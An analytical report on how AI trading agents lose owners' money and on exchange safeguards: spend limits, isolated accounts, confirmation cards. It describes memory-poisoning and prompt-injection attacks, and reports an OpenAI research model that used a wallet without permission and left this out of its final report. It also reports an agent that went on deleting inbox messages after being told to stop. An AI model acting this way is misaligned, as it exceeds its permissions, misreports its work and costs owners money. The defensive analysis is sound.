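Newer work has done more to refine the description of the problem than to measure it. Mao and colleagues distinguish three forms of the attack. In the first, an attacker writes false content through any channel the agent records, including transaction notes and messages from other agents. In the second, which applies to agents that search their memory by meaning, the attacker crafts entries that are retrieved more readily than honest ones. In the third, the attacker exploits outdated entries, such as an old spending rule or a description of last month's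 market.

As defences, the paper proposes recording the source and time of each memory entry, rejecting entries from untrusted sources, and making old ones expire. It also suggests checking the agent's memories of its transactions against the blockchain, which the agent can't rewrite. These ideas are sensible, and the blockchain check should be fairly easy for transfers, but the paper doesn't test any of them or give success rates for current models. It also doesn't list memory separately among the 12 attack paths it compares. Of those, it considers the most immediate risks to be injected text that triggers a transaction, false data from a tool, a tool that changes an order, and a plugin with a hidden backdoor.

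If an exchange agent can't withdraw funds, a false memory can't change where it sends them, but it could still affect what the agent buys. Mao and colleagues describe planted "learned experiences" that favour the trades an attacker wants, and warn that the change may be too gradual to notice.

### Plain error

Missing memory can cost an agent's owner as much money as false memory, even without an attacker. Nik Pash, who worked at OpenAI, created an agent called Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn this into $1 million, according to the crypto news site ForkLog. Strangers then created a joke token with the agent's name and gave the agent 5 per cent of the supply. In February 2026, a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, saying that his uncle needed treatment for tetanus, and the agent sent him its entire holding of the joke token.

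ForkLog puts the tokens' value at about $250,000. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, gives $441,000. Neither number is a good measure of the loss, because prices of joke tokens move quickly and the recipient probably couldn't have sold so many at the quoted price.

The sources also give different causes. The OECD entry says the agent misinterpreted a request for a small donation. The agent wrote that it had meant to send $4. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the transfer to a session crash that erased the agent's knowledge of its balance but left its wallet files intact. The agent then supposedly mistook its whole holding for a purchase it had just made. This is the only account that explains why the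 agent sent everything, but it needs a better source. The three accounts are compatible, since an agent can intend a small gift and be wrong about how much it has.

The case is hard to attribute to a single cause. A stranger's message started it, and the agent's willingness to give money to strangers was itself a problem. But the stranger openly asked for a small sum, and nothing in his message gave the agent a reason to send the whole balance.

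The best evidence on exchange orders comes from tests by Coinbase. They found that Claude on the web asks before ordering, ChatGPT orders in one turn and Claude's desktop app mostly refuses. On the web, both assistants "reliably" placed orders when the instructions were clear, with every model except GPT-5.5 Pro, which didn't seem to find the Coinbase connection by itself. Coinbase doesn't say how many orders it tried or how many went wrong, so we can't tell how common the errors are.

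When weaker models chose the dollar pair instead of the USDC pair, the mistake would usually have cost little. Confusing two unrelated tokens with similar names could cost the whole amount. Refusing an instruction can also lose the owner money. If an agent declines to sell in a falling market, its owner might not notice for some time.

Coinbase's instructions for agents also describe less obvious ways to get an order wrong. When an agent switches from buying to selling, it has to clear the field that held the amount to spend, or the old value may remain. Futures orders specify a number of contracts instead of a sum of money, and the contract codes change on a schedule. A market order can cost more than the estimate because the price may move before it executes. Coinbase rejects some of these mistakes, such as a market order for futures that specifies a sum in dollars, but it can't detect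 a well-formed order for the wrong quantity.

Mao and colleagues point out that an agent may reason correctly about a transaction and still encode it wrongly, for instance by mixing up units. Coinbase's payment tool, for example, has an optional price ceiling counted in millionths of a USDC, so an agent has to write 1,000,000 to mean one USDC. Confusing the two units changes the amount by a factor of a million. Coinbase limits the damage with its own 5 USDC ceiling, which the agent can lower but not raise.

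Timeouts can also cause errors. If the connection fails after an agent sends a payment but before it gets an answer, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. Coinbase tells agents to attach a unique identifier to each payment and reuse it when they retry, so that its server can recognise the repeat. An agent that creates a new identifier for the retry can tie up the money a second time. Retrying may be sensible, and people make the same mistake when they click twice on a slow web page.

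### The model's own judgment

On 26 June 2026, a research model at OpenAI spent test currency from a wallet it had no permission to use. The currency was ether on Sepolia, a version of the Ethereum network for testing software. Test ether has no real value, but publishing a program on Sepolia still requires a fee paid in it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model's task was to update a crypto trading app and get its code running on Sepolia. OpenAI had not given it a funded wallet or permission to spend tokens.

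The model first tried to get test ether from services that hand it out for free, but failed. It then wrote a program to check 362 wallet addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, the sets of words that give access to a wallet, and found one with enough test ether. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*, the model used that wallet's private key to sign the transaction that published its code. It didn't send ether to any other wallet, and the account lost only the network fees.

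The question of permission came up in the model's reasoning. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes a line from that reasoning about whether using publicly known keys and funds is ethical. The model then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and worthless, and went ahead. Nobody had misled it, and it hadn't mixed up wallets. OpenAI concluded that the model had relied on its own estimate of the harm when it should have had the account holder's permission.

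The model's final report left out both the borrowed wallet and the spending. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* says that the agent hid what it had done. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes OpenAI as saying that the final response "did not disclose" it. OpenAI's wording is more cautious and probably fairer, because a summary can omit something without being meant to conceal it. Either way, an account owner relying on the report would not learn about the spending. OpenAI found the incident only on 25 September, in an audit of earlier runs.

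One incident with worthless tokens doesn't show that the model would take real money. Their lack of value was part of its justification, so it might have acted differently with real ether. It is more worrying that the model decided on its own to take the tokens instead of stopping to report that it had no funds. OpenAI had disclosed six other cases on 16 September, including one in which a model used an exposed API key without authorisation and then made up figures it couldn't retrieve. OpenAI says these disclosures aren't meant to show how often such behaviour occurs.

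The nearest equivalent for someone with an exchange account might be an agent that runs out of dollars in the portfolio it is supposed to use. It finds money in another portfolio, or a second API key in a file, and reasons that the owner wants the trade and won't mind. OpenAI's disclosure includes no such case, but the steps are no harder than the ones its model took. Afterwards, OpenAI added safeguards to keep models off the live internet in such tests and extended its monitoring to all traffic. Neither measure relies on the model to judge correctly what it is permitted to do.

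### Which causes do better models reduce?

Better models should make fewer simple errors. Coinbase recommends models with stronger reasoning for vague or complicated requests because they handle missing details better, and it saw only weaker models use the wrong trading pair. But an agent can't work out by reasoning alone what it owned before a crash, or whether a payment went through before the connection failed. It has to look these up, and a better model helps mainly by being more likely to do so.

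They also seem to reduce obedience to injected text, though less dependably. The improvement was large in Patlan and colleagues' tests, but in Zscaler's, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is not a small or cheap model, paid for the fake licence. Zscaler's attacker may not have written the page with a particular model in mind, so a determined attacker might do better. The bank attack required some competence from the model, which had to restore the forbidden characters to deliver the code.

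False memories are harder to fix this way. If a planted record is consistent with everything else the agent knows, even a perfect reasoner has no grounds for rejecting it. The agent needs separate evidence of who wrote the record, or a way to ask the owner that works no matter what the record says. The training result shows that models can learn to be more suspicious of their memories, but a model that was too suspicious would lose the benefit of having them.

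When the cause is the model's own judgment, greater ability may make the problem worse. When OpenAI's model couldn't get free test ether, it was able to write a search program, find a funded wallet and sign with that wallet's key. A weaker model would probably have given up. Training can presumably teach a model to stop when it lacks permission, but that is a different skill from finishing tasks, and an agent that is better at finishing tasks will find more ways around obstacles.

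## How far can permissions limit the loss?

Permissions and spend limits can reduce the damage when an agent does something its owner didn't want. To judge by how much, the owner has to work out how much they could lose if every permitted action went badly. That depends mostly on how much money the agent can reach. Spend limits slow the loss, and a ban on withdrawals protects less than most people would expect.

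### What a key or scope permits

Coinbase offers four permissions on API keys for its main app. View covers balances and transaction history, Trade covers buying and selling, and Receive covers creating addresses for incoming payments. Transfer covers sending and receiving funds, on and off Coinbase. The user picks from these when creating the key, and Coinbase's servers refuse any request that the chosen permissions don't cover.

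The Transfer permission may let an agent withdraw crypto, even though Coinbase's command-line program for agents has no withdrawal command. An agent that can read the key doesn't have to use that program. If the program uses the same kind of key, the agent could send its own withdrawal request to the API. An owner can avoid this risk by leaving Transfer off and moving money between portfolios by hand.

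OAuth scopes are narrower. Coinbase has separate scopes for buying (`wallet:buys:create`), selling, converting, sending crypto and making withdrawals, so in principle a user could let an application buy without letting it sell. Another scope gives the application a refresh token that lets it renew its access without a new sign-in, so a grant can last long after the user has forgotten it. Digital Surge, an Australian exchange, makes each agent's grant expire after about 30 days.

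Digital Surge also prevents agents from changing the account's password, second factor, saved bank accounts or address book. Protecting the saved bank accounts and address book matters even when the agent can't make withdrawals, because an agent that could edit a saved bank account could replace it with a thief's and wait for the owner to withdraw money.

These permissions limit the kinds of action an agent can take, but not their size or price. An agent with permission to buy can spend $20 on bitcoin or the account's entire balance on a memecoin.

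### A separate pot of money

The simplest way to limit how much an agent can lose is to give it separate funds. Coinbase advises customers to create a separate portfolio, fund it with only what they are willing to risk, and restrict the agent to it. In its launch post, Coinbase compared its planned controls to giving someone a gift card instead of a bank account. The comparison fits an isolated portfolio, but customers can also connect their main account, and then it holds only if they set their own limits.

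Coinbase's isolated portfolios can trade only spot crypto, meaning coins bought and sold outright. US futures are one of the riskiest products, and they usually involve leverage, which lets a trader take a position larger than the money behind it. They are available only in the customer's default portfolio, so an owner who wants the agent to trade them has to give it access to that portfolio, which is the least isolated and probably holds other assets too.

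The isolation also depends on which portfolios the owner approves. Transfers between portfolios don't count towards Coinbase's spend limits, so an agent with access to two portfolios can presumably treat them as one.

According to Binance, its agents instead trade in a dedicated sub-account that starts out empty, and only the owner can move money into it from the main account. If the owner allows margin trading (trading with borrowed money) or futures, losses can mount very quickly. At ten times leverage, a 10 per cent move against a position wipes out all the money backing it.

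Binance relies heavily on this boundary. Cadena 3's *Binance permite a agentes de IA operar*, citing a TechCrunch interview, reports that Binance sets no separate cap on how much an agent may trade or lose, so the sum in the sub-account is effectively the limit. When asked what would happen if an agent were manipulated through prompt injection, Jeff Li, a vice-president of product at Binance, again pointed to the sub-account. He also said that Binance can't see an agent's reasoning, because it takes place on the user's computer or in the AI application. Binance would therefore have trouble telling whether a bad order resulted from manipulation or from the agent's own poor judgment.

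Separate funding is now normal for this kind of product. Finance Magnates counted at least 10 retail brokers and platform vendors that connected agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026, and all of them isolated the clients' funds. Customers of the brokerage Robinhood had opened more than 70,000 accounts for their agents by early July, according to The Information. The agents can trade with the money in those accounts without a person approving each transaction.

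If the agent can only use a separate pot of money, the owner can easily estimate the worst-case loss from its balance, at least without leverage. If the owner refills the pot after every loss, total losses can exceed that balance.

### Coinbase's spend limits

Coinbase for Agents does not cap orders unless the user sets a limit. The user can set a dollar limit for each order and another for the total of all orders in the last 24 hours. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) confirms that Coinbase announced these controls on 11 November. The limits also apply to orders that the user approves in ChatGPT.

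A per-order limit does little by itself, because an agent can place another order straight away. One of Coinbase's tools also lets the agent look up its current limits, which helps it plan legitimate trades but could help an attacker who controlled its output keep every order just below the cap. The 24-hour limit restricts the total across orders. It covers the previous 24 hours rather than a calendar day, so an agent can't use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after.

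Coinbase checks edited orders as well as new ones, so an agent can't place a small order and then enlarge it past the limit. It refuses any order whose value it can't work out. A limit of zero pauses all new orders without disconnecting the agent, which can still cancel existing ones.

Coinbase exempts several actions from the limits:

- closing a position;
- take-profit and stop-loss exits attached to an order, which sell automatically when the price reaches a chosen level;
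- conversions, such as dollars into USDC;
- transfers between the customer's own portfolios.

The first two exemptions make sense, because a limit that blocked the agent from selling could leave the owner stuck with a falling investment. But an agent can close a good position at a terrible price. Coinbase's guide doesn't define "closing a position", a phrase that usually refers to futures and other derivatives. If it also covered the sale of coins bought outright, an agent could sell a whole holding in one order regardless of the limits.

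Payments for data have a separate limit of 5 USDC each, which doesn't cap the total for a session or a day. Coinbase says additional spending controls may apply but gives no figures. Without such controls, 200 payments could cost up to 1,000 USDC, and they can't be reversed once settled.

The providers come from a list that Coinbase maintains, which includes the analytics firms Glassnode and Nansen, so an agent is more likely to waste money on them than to send it to a thief. But the payments come from the customer's ordinary USDC balance, which an isolated portfolio may not protect. The official ChatGPT plugin avoids this problem because it has no payment tool.

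### Stopping after a loss

A spend limit controls how much an agent trades, not how much it loses. Coinbase's third control, auto-stop, blocks the agent from placing trades if the portfolio falls by more than a percentage the user chooses. The Paypers gives the example of 5 per cent. The agent can't trade again until the user turns trading back on in the app.

Neither The Paypers nor PYMNTS explains how often Coinbase checks the loss, or whether it measures from the first deposit, the start of the day or the portfolio's highest value. An hourly check would do little to stop an agent that makes all its bad trades in two minutes. If the loss were measured from the start of each day, a portfolio could lose 4 per cent a day indefinitely without triggering a 5 per cent stop.

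Auto-stop also seems to leave existing investments alone. If the agent has put the whole portfolio into a falling token, blocking its next trade won't prevent further losses. Selling everything automatically would be risky too, since it could lock in a loss during a brief fall.

The owner sets all of these controls in their Coinbase account, which requires a password and a second factor. A browser agent working in the owner's logged-in session might be able to change them unless Coinbase asks for the second factor again.

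### Limits written into a prompt

A user can also tell the agent the most it may spend. Coinbase suggests this for data payments, with an example budget of 1 USDC, but warns that such an instruction is "not a server-enforced session spending limit".

Coinbase checks a server-side limit by adding up the orders from its own records. A limit in the prompt works only if the model keeps track of the limit, totals its spending correctly and stops in time. The total may be wrong after a failed payment, and a new conversation may start with no record of what the last one spent. Injected text or a false memory can also contradict the limit. In their tests, Patlan and colleagues planted a false record that the owner had already approved the action.

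Prompts are still useful for instructions an exchange can't check, such as "don't buy anything because of a social media post". A sensible owner would treat prompts as requests and set the actual limits elsewhere.

Besides the cap on each order, the settings file for CCXT's local program can hold a 24-hour cap and a list of permitted trading pairs, so an owner could allow only bitcoin and ether. These rules are harder to break than instructions in a prompt, but a coding agent on the same machine may be able to edit the file.

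For that reason, CCXT also recommends using a key without withdrawal permission and setting an IP allowlist at the exchange, which restricts the key to specified internet addresses. CCXT says that both protections hold even if someone compromises the user's machine. That is true of the withdrawal restriction, but the allowlist does not stop an intruder who controls the machine from sending orders from its permitted address. The allowlist is better protection against someone who copies the key and uses it elsewhere.

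### How Binance and Kraken compare

Kraken, another large exchange, provides a server for agents that runs on the user's own machine. It groups its tools into "services". By default, the agent gets market data, read access to the account and paper trading (simulated orders at live prices). The user has to add the "trade" service before the agent can place real orders.

The "funding" service lets the agent start withdrawals. If the user signs in through the browser, Kraken issues a key with no withdrawal rights, but users can also supply their own key with more permissions. The choice of services is only a setting on the user's machine, so it is safer to forbid withdrawals in the key's permissions.

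Kraken also lets users set position size limits and a list of allowed trading pairs on the key. I think the list of pairs matters more than its brief mention in Kraken's safety notes suggests, because a thief who can only trade needs a suitable market. Coinbase plans to let users choose between product categories such as crypto, stocks and derivatives. That would be a much coarser limit, since bitcoin and an obscure token both count as crypto.

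Binance has no spend limit, but it has an emergency stop. In one step, the owner can disconnect every agent, cancel all orders and close all positions in the sub-account. At Coinbase, revoking a connection leaves existing orders open. But Binance's emergency stop depends on the owner noticing the problem, which may be difficult if the agent trades at night.

| Control | Coinbase for Agents | Binance | Kraken |
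|---|---|---|---|
| Separate money for the agent | Optional portfolio, spot crypto only | Required sub-account, which can include margin and futures | No separate account in its agent guide |
| Cap on size | Per order and per 24 hours, if the user sets them | No separate cap | Position size limits on the key |
| Stop after a loss | Automatic, if the user sets a threshold | Manual emergency stop | None in its agent guide |
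| What the agent may trade | Product categories planned | Product types chosen at connection | Trading pairs chosen on the key |
| Withdrawals | No tool, apart from data payments of up to 5 USDC each | No scope | Possible with the funding service and a suitable key |

### A worked example

The figures in this example are an illustration, not data from a real account. Suppose a portfolio holds $1,000, and the owner has set caps of $100 per order and $500 per 24 hours. Let *s* be the share of each traded dollar that the owner loses through bad prices, fees or a later fall in value. The most that capped orders can lose in 24 hours is then

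daily loss ≤ $500 × *s*.

A loss of 1 per cent, which might come from fees and slightly bad prices, is $5. A loss of 50 per cent, which would require something much worse, is $250. The cap is the same in both cases, so the owner can infer little from it about the likely loss without some idea of *s*.

An auto-stop at 5 per cent, or $50, would cut the owner's loss from $250 to $100 if each $100 order loses half its value and Coinbase checks the portfolio after every order. The first order leaves the portfolio down by exactly $50. That isn't more than 5 per cent, so the agent can trade again. The second order brings the loss to $100, and the stop then blocks the third.

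| Share of each traded dollar lost | Daily loss with caps only | With a 5% stop checked after every order | With caps only, if every purchase has an exempt exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 | $5 | About $10 |
| 10% | $50 | $50 | $95 |
| 50% | $250 | $100 | $375 |
| 100% | $500 | $100 | $500 |

The last column shows how an exemption weakens the bound. Suppose the agent attaches a stop-loss exit to each $100 purchase, and the purchase and the sale each lose the same share of the money traded. Only the purchase counts towards the cap. At 50 per cent, the purchase turns $100 into $50 and the sale turns that into $25. Five such pairs lose $375 while using only $500 of the owner's cap.

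The other exemptions remove the cap on losses. If the agent can use the default portfolio, it might close a large futures position at a bad moment and lose more than $500 at once. A conversion between dollars and USDC should cost little, but the spend limits don't restrict how many the agent can make. Transfers can bring in money from other approved portfolios, so the owner can't assume that only $1,000 is at risk. Any data payments add to these losses.

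The example also assumes that orders fill at the value Coinbase estimated, that the agent uses no leverage, and that losses are visible immediately. The last assumption is doubtful when someone is trying to steal from the account. If a thief pushes up the price of a token before the agent buys it, a portfolio valued at the latest price shows no loss at first. The stop would trigger only after the price fell, and by then the agent might have used its whole daily allowance.

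Over a longer period, the stop matters more than the cap. With caps alone, losses of $250 a day would use up the $1,000 in four days. A loss of $5 a day is easy to overlook, but a stop measured from the original $1,000 would end it on the eleventh day, after a total loss of $51.

### Stealing with a key that can't withdraw

A thief can deliberately cause a loss of 50 per cent on a trade. With a key that can trade but not withdraw, the thief can't send the owner's coins to another address, but can still use them to buy something worthless that the thief is selling.

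Suppose a little-known token normally sells for $1. The thief owns some and offers it at $5, then uses the victim's key to place a large market buy order. The order takes the few cheaper offers first and then reaches the thief's. If the victim's account spends $500 at that price, it receives 100 tokens worth about $100, and the thief makes about $400. The thief can withdraw the proceeds from their own account, where the restrictions on the victim's key don't apply. The thief can also do the reverse and make the victim's account sell them valuable coins too cheaply.

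This requires a thin market, one with few other offers. In the main bitcoin market, many sellers ask close to the current price, so a $500 order would be filled before it reached the thief's overpriced offer.

Thieves tried this on a large scale at Binance in March 2018. They had collected customers' login details for about two months, partly through a fake site whose address differed from Binance's only by dots under two letters. According to Binance (2018), they then created a trading API key for each account. On 7 March, within two minutes, they used the keys to buy large amounts of Viacoin, a thinly traded cryptocurrency. They used another 31 accounts they had prepared to sell Viacoin to the victims at the inflated price.

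The thieves immediately tried to withdraw the bitcoin from those 31 accounts, but Binance's automatic monitoring had already halted all withdrawals. Binance also froze the Viacoin that the thieves had deposited. The money was therefore saved by a block on the accounts that received it, and a ban on withdrawals from the victims' accounts would have made no difference.

Binance wrote that all funds were safe, which was not quite true for every customer. Some victims had bought from ordinary traders, and Binance said it couldn't reverse those trades. Fortune's *This Crypto Exchange Is Offering a $250,000 Bounty for Hacker Tip-Offs* (2018) also reports this. One customer told Motherboard that their balance had dropped from 0.55 to 0.04 bitcoin, or by roughly $5,000 at the time. They received some Viacoin for it, so the real loss was somewhat smaller. It isn't clear whether Binance later reversed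 that customer's trades.

In 2022, API keys for exchange accounts leaked from 3Commas, a company that ran trading bots and had been given the keys by its customers. 3Commas dismissed reports of a leak as false rumours in December, but later that month its chief executive, Yuriy Sorokin, confirmed that keys published by an anonymous Twitter user were genuine. SiliconANGLE's *Crypto trading service 3Commas confirms massive API key leak from hack* (2022) describes a published set of 100,000 keys, while ForkLog says that the attackers had around 100,000 but published only 10,000.

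Estimates of the losses also differ. SiliconANGLE cites a group of traders who said they had lost about $22 million. The newsletter writer Molly White gives $14.8 million for 44 confirmed victims and thinks the real total was probably much higher. The cause of some early losses is less clear. Blockworks' *Crypto Trading Bot Platform 3Commas Rocked By Critical API Leak* says three customers of the exchange FTX fell for phishing sites in October, while White treats that month's thefts as the first sign of the leak.

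3Commas' customers had supplied the keys to let bots trade, so the thieves probably used much the same method as in 2018. After the leak, 3Commas asked Binance, KuCoin and other exchanges to revoke every key connected to its service. If an AI application stores access tokens for thousands of exchange accounts, a break-in could likewise expose all of those customers at once, including the ones who had been careful.

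In a 2024 theft that didn't involve an API key, a Chinese trader lost $1 million from a Binance account after installing Aggr, a browser extension that was supposed to show market data. TechCentral.ie's *Crypto trader loses $1m due to Chrome plugin* (2024) reports that the extension stole cookies, which let the thief into the account without the password or second factor. The thief then made leveraged trades in several thin markets, including QTUM and DASH against bitcoin, according to Bitcoinist's *Chinese crypto trader loses $1 million from Binance after Chrome plugin exploit*. These details come mainly from the victim's own investigation.

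imToken's *Beware of Malicious Chrome Extensions and AI Video Scams* explains the method with bitcoin that trades at $70,000 and a scammer who offers it for $80,000. Bitcoin is a poor example, because cheaper sellers would normally fill the order first, which is presumably why the thief chose QTUM and DASH. The thief may have traded instead of withdrawing because a withdrawal would have required the second factor.

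Limits on agent connections would probably have helped in only one of these cases. In 2018, the thieves used customers' login details to create their own keys, and in 2024 the thief worked inside a logged-in session, so limits on existing keys wouldn't have applied in either case. But the 3Commas thieves used keys that customers had made for that service. A size limit or a short list of trading pairs on those keys would have reduced the losses, and an IP allowlist of 3Commas' servers would have blocked anyone using the keys from elsewhere.

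The three cases all involved stolen credentials. If a thief instead used injected text to make an agent buy the token, the agent's limits would apply to every order. The IP allowlist wouldn't help, because the orders would come from the usual address. A list of permitted trading pairs would be the best protection, since an agent that can only trade bitcoin and ether against dollars can't buy the thief's token. If the exchange doesn't offer such a list, a low daily cap at least limits how much the thief can take before the owner checks the account.

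## What does a confirmation step protect against?

A confirmation step requires the account owner to approve a specific order or transfer before it goes ahead. This lets the owner reject a $200 order they didn't want, which a spend limit would treat the same as a $200 order they did want. How much the step protects them depends on what displays the prompt, what blocks the transaction if nobody approves it, and whether the owner reads the prompt carefully.

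### Four designs

In the simplest design, the model describes the order in the chat and waits for the user to agree. The Australian exchange Digital Surge requires an agent to request an estimate before it trades, but its guide says only that the agent "should confirm with you before executing". An agent that skipped the question could presumably still trade. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

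An attacker can bypass a confirmation question in the chat by getting text into the model's input, such as a false memory that the owner has already agreed. The model also writes the summary the owner reads, so it could describe one order and send another. Asking in the chat still helps catch mistakes, because it shows the owner how the model understood the request. Coinbase recommends it for weaker models.

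An AI application can instead hold a tool call until the user clicks to allow it. Ordinary software enforces the hold, so the model can't release the call itself. To get around the prompt, an attacker has to control the application, change its settings, or find a user who has turned prompts off. But the exchange can't verify that anyone saw a prompt, so a thief with a stolen access token can send orders without one.

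ChatGPT's payment sheet is a more elaborate version of this design. According to OpenAI, the seller's server supplies the list of items and the total, and ChatGPT opens the sheet. When the user clicks "buy", ChatGPT sends the server a token representing the payment method. Without the click, the seller presumably has no token to charge.

A financial service can also supply its own confirmation card and execute the order only after the user approves it. Injected text can still lead the model to propose a bad order, but it can't approve one. To forge the approval, an attacker would need control of the service, the application that displays the card, or the user's browser.

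Finally, the transaction can open in a separate wallet window or on a hardware wallet, a small device that keeps the private key off the computer. The blockchain network rejects any transaction without a valid signature, so neither the model nor the AI application can complete one alone. The attacker has to compromise the wallet or persuade the owner to sign a transaction they have misunderstood. A hardware wallet can protect the owner even if the computer is infected, provided its screen shows the transaction in a form the owner can read.

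| Design | Who draws the prompt | Who enforces it | What an attacker must control to get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the chat | The model | Nobody outside the model | Some of the text the model reads |
| Prompt before a tool call | The AI application | The AI application | The application or its settings, or a stolen access token |
| Service's own card | The exchange or other service | The service's server | The service, the application showing the card, or the browser |
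| Wallet window or device | The wallet software or device | The network, which requires a signature | The wallet, or what the owner believes they are signing |

None of these controls is necessary if the owner approves a bad transaction without noticing.

### Coinbase's card and the connection without one

The Paypers reports that Coinbase's ChatGPT plugin shows a confirmation card for every new order, edit, cancellation and conversion from dollars to USDC. Reading a balance doesn't require one. Confirming edits matters because an agent could otherwise get approval for a small order and then enlarge it. Cancellations also need confirmation because an agent that cancels a stop-loss order leaves the owner exposed to a fall in price.

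OpenAI's *Add UI to your MCP server* explains that a service's MCP server returns the card and ChatGPT displays it in an iframe, a web page embedded in another page. Coinbase can therefore decide what the card contains, but the user relies on ChatGPT to display it. This requires only a little extra trust from someone who already lets ChatGPT hold an access token. A prompt in Coinbase's own mobile app would be more independent of ChatGPT.

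OpenAI also advises developers to keep their tools useful without a card, so that ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex can complete a task either way. That is sensible for a restaurant search, but for trading it would defeat the purpose of the card if the model could execute an order by calling the order tool directly. The Paypers reports that no order executes until the user approves it, so Coinbase's server presumably refuses such calls. Neither The Paypers nor iProUP explains how the server verifies that a person clicked.

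Coinbase's custom connection to ChatGPT has no such card. According to iProUP, it requires the account holder's consent, permissions in ChatGPT and explicit authorisation for financial operations. The account holder can apparently give these in advance. Automated trading requires this, but it means that nobody has to review each order. Whether the account holder is asked before an order is placed then depends on the AI application.

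The custom connection is also the only way to trade Coinbase's global derivatives through ChatGPT. These include perpetual futures, which are leveraged bets on a price, with no expiry date. So the riskiest products are available only through the connection that doesn't require a card. There may be a good commercial reason for this, since people who trade such products often want automation, but for safety these are the products that most need a card.

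The confirmation card protects only orders that come through the plugin, so an owner who wants to approve every order should also check that no older custom connection is still active.

### Base MCP's wallet window

With Base MCP, the user follows a link from the agent and approves each transaction in their own wallet. BeInCrypto's *Can ChatGPT Manage Your Crypto Wallet?* reports that the review window shows the changes in the user's assets. To show these in advance, a wallet has to simulate the transaction by running it against the current state of the blockchain without submitting it. A summary such as "You send 200 USDC and receive 0.0031 bitcoin" is much easier to check than the coded instructions the wallet signs.

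To deposit money with the lending service Moonwell, the agent asks the user to approve a batch of three operations, which give Moonwell permission to take the tokens, enter the market and make the deposit. Coinbase says that either all the operations succeed or none does. The user therefore clicks once instead of three times and isn't left with a half-finished deposit. But the user has to find any bad operation in a longer list, and some batches may include a token allowance that remains after the deposit.

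The approval link is less secure than the signature. Base's *Approval Mode*, an instruction file for agents, tells the agent to label the link "Approve Transaction" instead of showing the raw web address. If the agent can run commands on the machine, it should also open the link automatically. This makes the process easier for beginners, but it teaches them to approve transactions on a page the agent has chosen. A manipulated agent could send them to an imitation of the wallet instead. Users can avoid this by checking the address in the browser before they approve anything, or by opening the wallet themselves if it lists pending requests.

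Base also warns that it may add other modes later, and tells agents to follow the server's tool descriptions if a future tool skips approval. Users who rely on the approval step may therefore not have it in every later version.

### What the owner needs to see

A confirmation should show every detail that could turn the intended transaction into a different one.

| Detail | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
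| Asset | A token with a similar name, or a futures contract instead of the coin |
| Direction | A sale instead of a purchase |
| Amount and unit | 200 coins instead of $200 worth |
| Order type | A limit order that may execute weeks later |
| Price bound | A purchase far above the usual price |
| Destination | A transfer to a stranger's address |

The approval must apply to exactly the values the owner was shown. The exchange can do this by storing the proposed order, displaying it from its own records, and executing only the stored version after the click. If the agent changes anything, the exchange should show a new confirmation card. A wallet signature ties the approval to the transaction mathematically, because changing even one character of the transaction makes the signature invalid. But the signature covers the encoded transaction, not the wallet's description of it, so the owner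 is protected only if the description matches the transaction.

The agent also must not be able to give the approval itself. A confirmation card on a web page is weak protection against a browser agent that can press the button, and another extension could forge the click. Requiring approval on a second device avoids this, as long as the agent can't operate that device too.

Even an accurate card may not show the final cost of a market order. Suppose a user wants 100 units of a little-known token that last traded at $2, so the card estimates a cost of $200 before fees. Sellers are offering 40 tokens at $2, another 30 at $2.50 and another 30 at $4. These figures are an illustration, and the result depends on how the agent writes the order:

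| Order | Tokens received | Cost before fees | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 100 tokens at the market price | 100 | $275 | $2.75 |
| Spend $200 at the market price | 81.25 | $200 | $2.46 |
| Buy up to 100 tokens at $2.10 or less | 40, with the rest of the order left open | $80 | $2.00 |

The first order costs $275, which is 37.5 per cent more than the estimate, although the agent did what the user approved. A careful exchange would base its estimate on the current offers, but these can change before the user approves the order. Coinbase calculates an order's value when the agent submits it, and excludes fees. It tells agents buying at the market price to specify how much to spend, which prevents this kind of overspending.

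But the user would still overpay. At the last price of $2, the 81.25 tokens are worth $162.50, so $37.50 of the $200 goes to sellers with expensive offers. Only the limit order caps the price. Coinbase already requires limit orders for stocks outside regular trading hours, according to CoinGape's *Coinbase Launches ChatGPT Plugin for Trading Stocks, Crypto and Derivatives*. For $200 of bitcoin in a busy market, the difference would usually be too small to matter.

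### Do people notice bad requests?

Some users can't judge a confirmation card even if they read it carefully. Segundo Carranza, a cybersecurity analyst, told iProUP that someone who doesn't know a market order from a limit order, or a futures contract from an ordinary purchase, won't notice when the agent has confused them. Trading by chat appeals most to people who don't want to learn these differences, so the problem may be common.

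People who understand a confirmation request may still stop reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people who have to click "approve" many times pay less attention to what they are approving. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which ask before they run commands or change files.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they pay more attention to some requests than others. The comparison is rough, though, since users may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach.

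In a more direct experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The command would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The detection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

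This rate is worryingly low, but it is probably a poor estimate of how often people would catch a bad order. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Shell commands are also harder to read than "buy $5,000 of an unknown token". The fall from 17 to 5 per cent may partly reflect differences between testers, since each saw only one dangerous prompt and the fastest clickers may have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these prompts with an automated check. Still, I expect some of the decline to carry over to anyone who approves dozens of trades a day.

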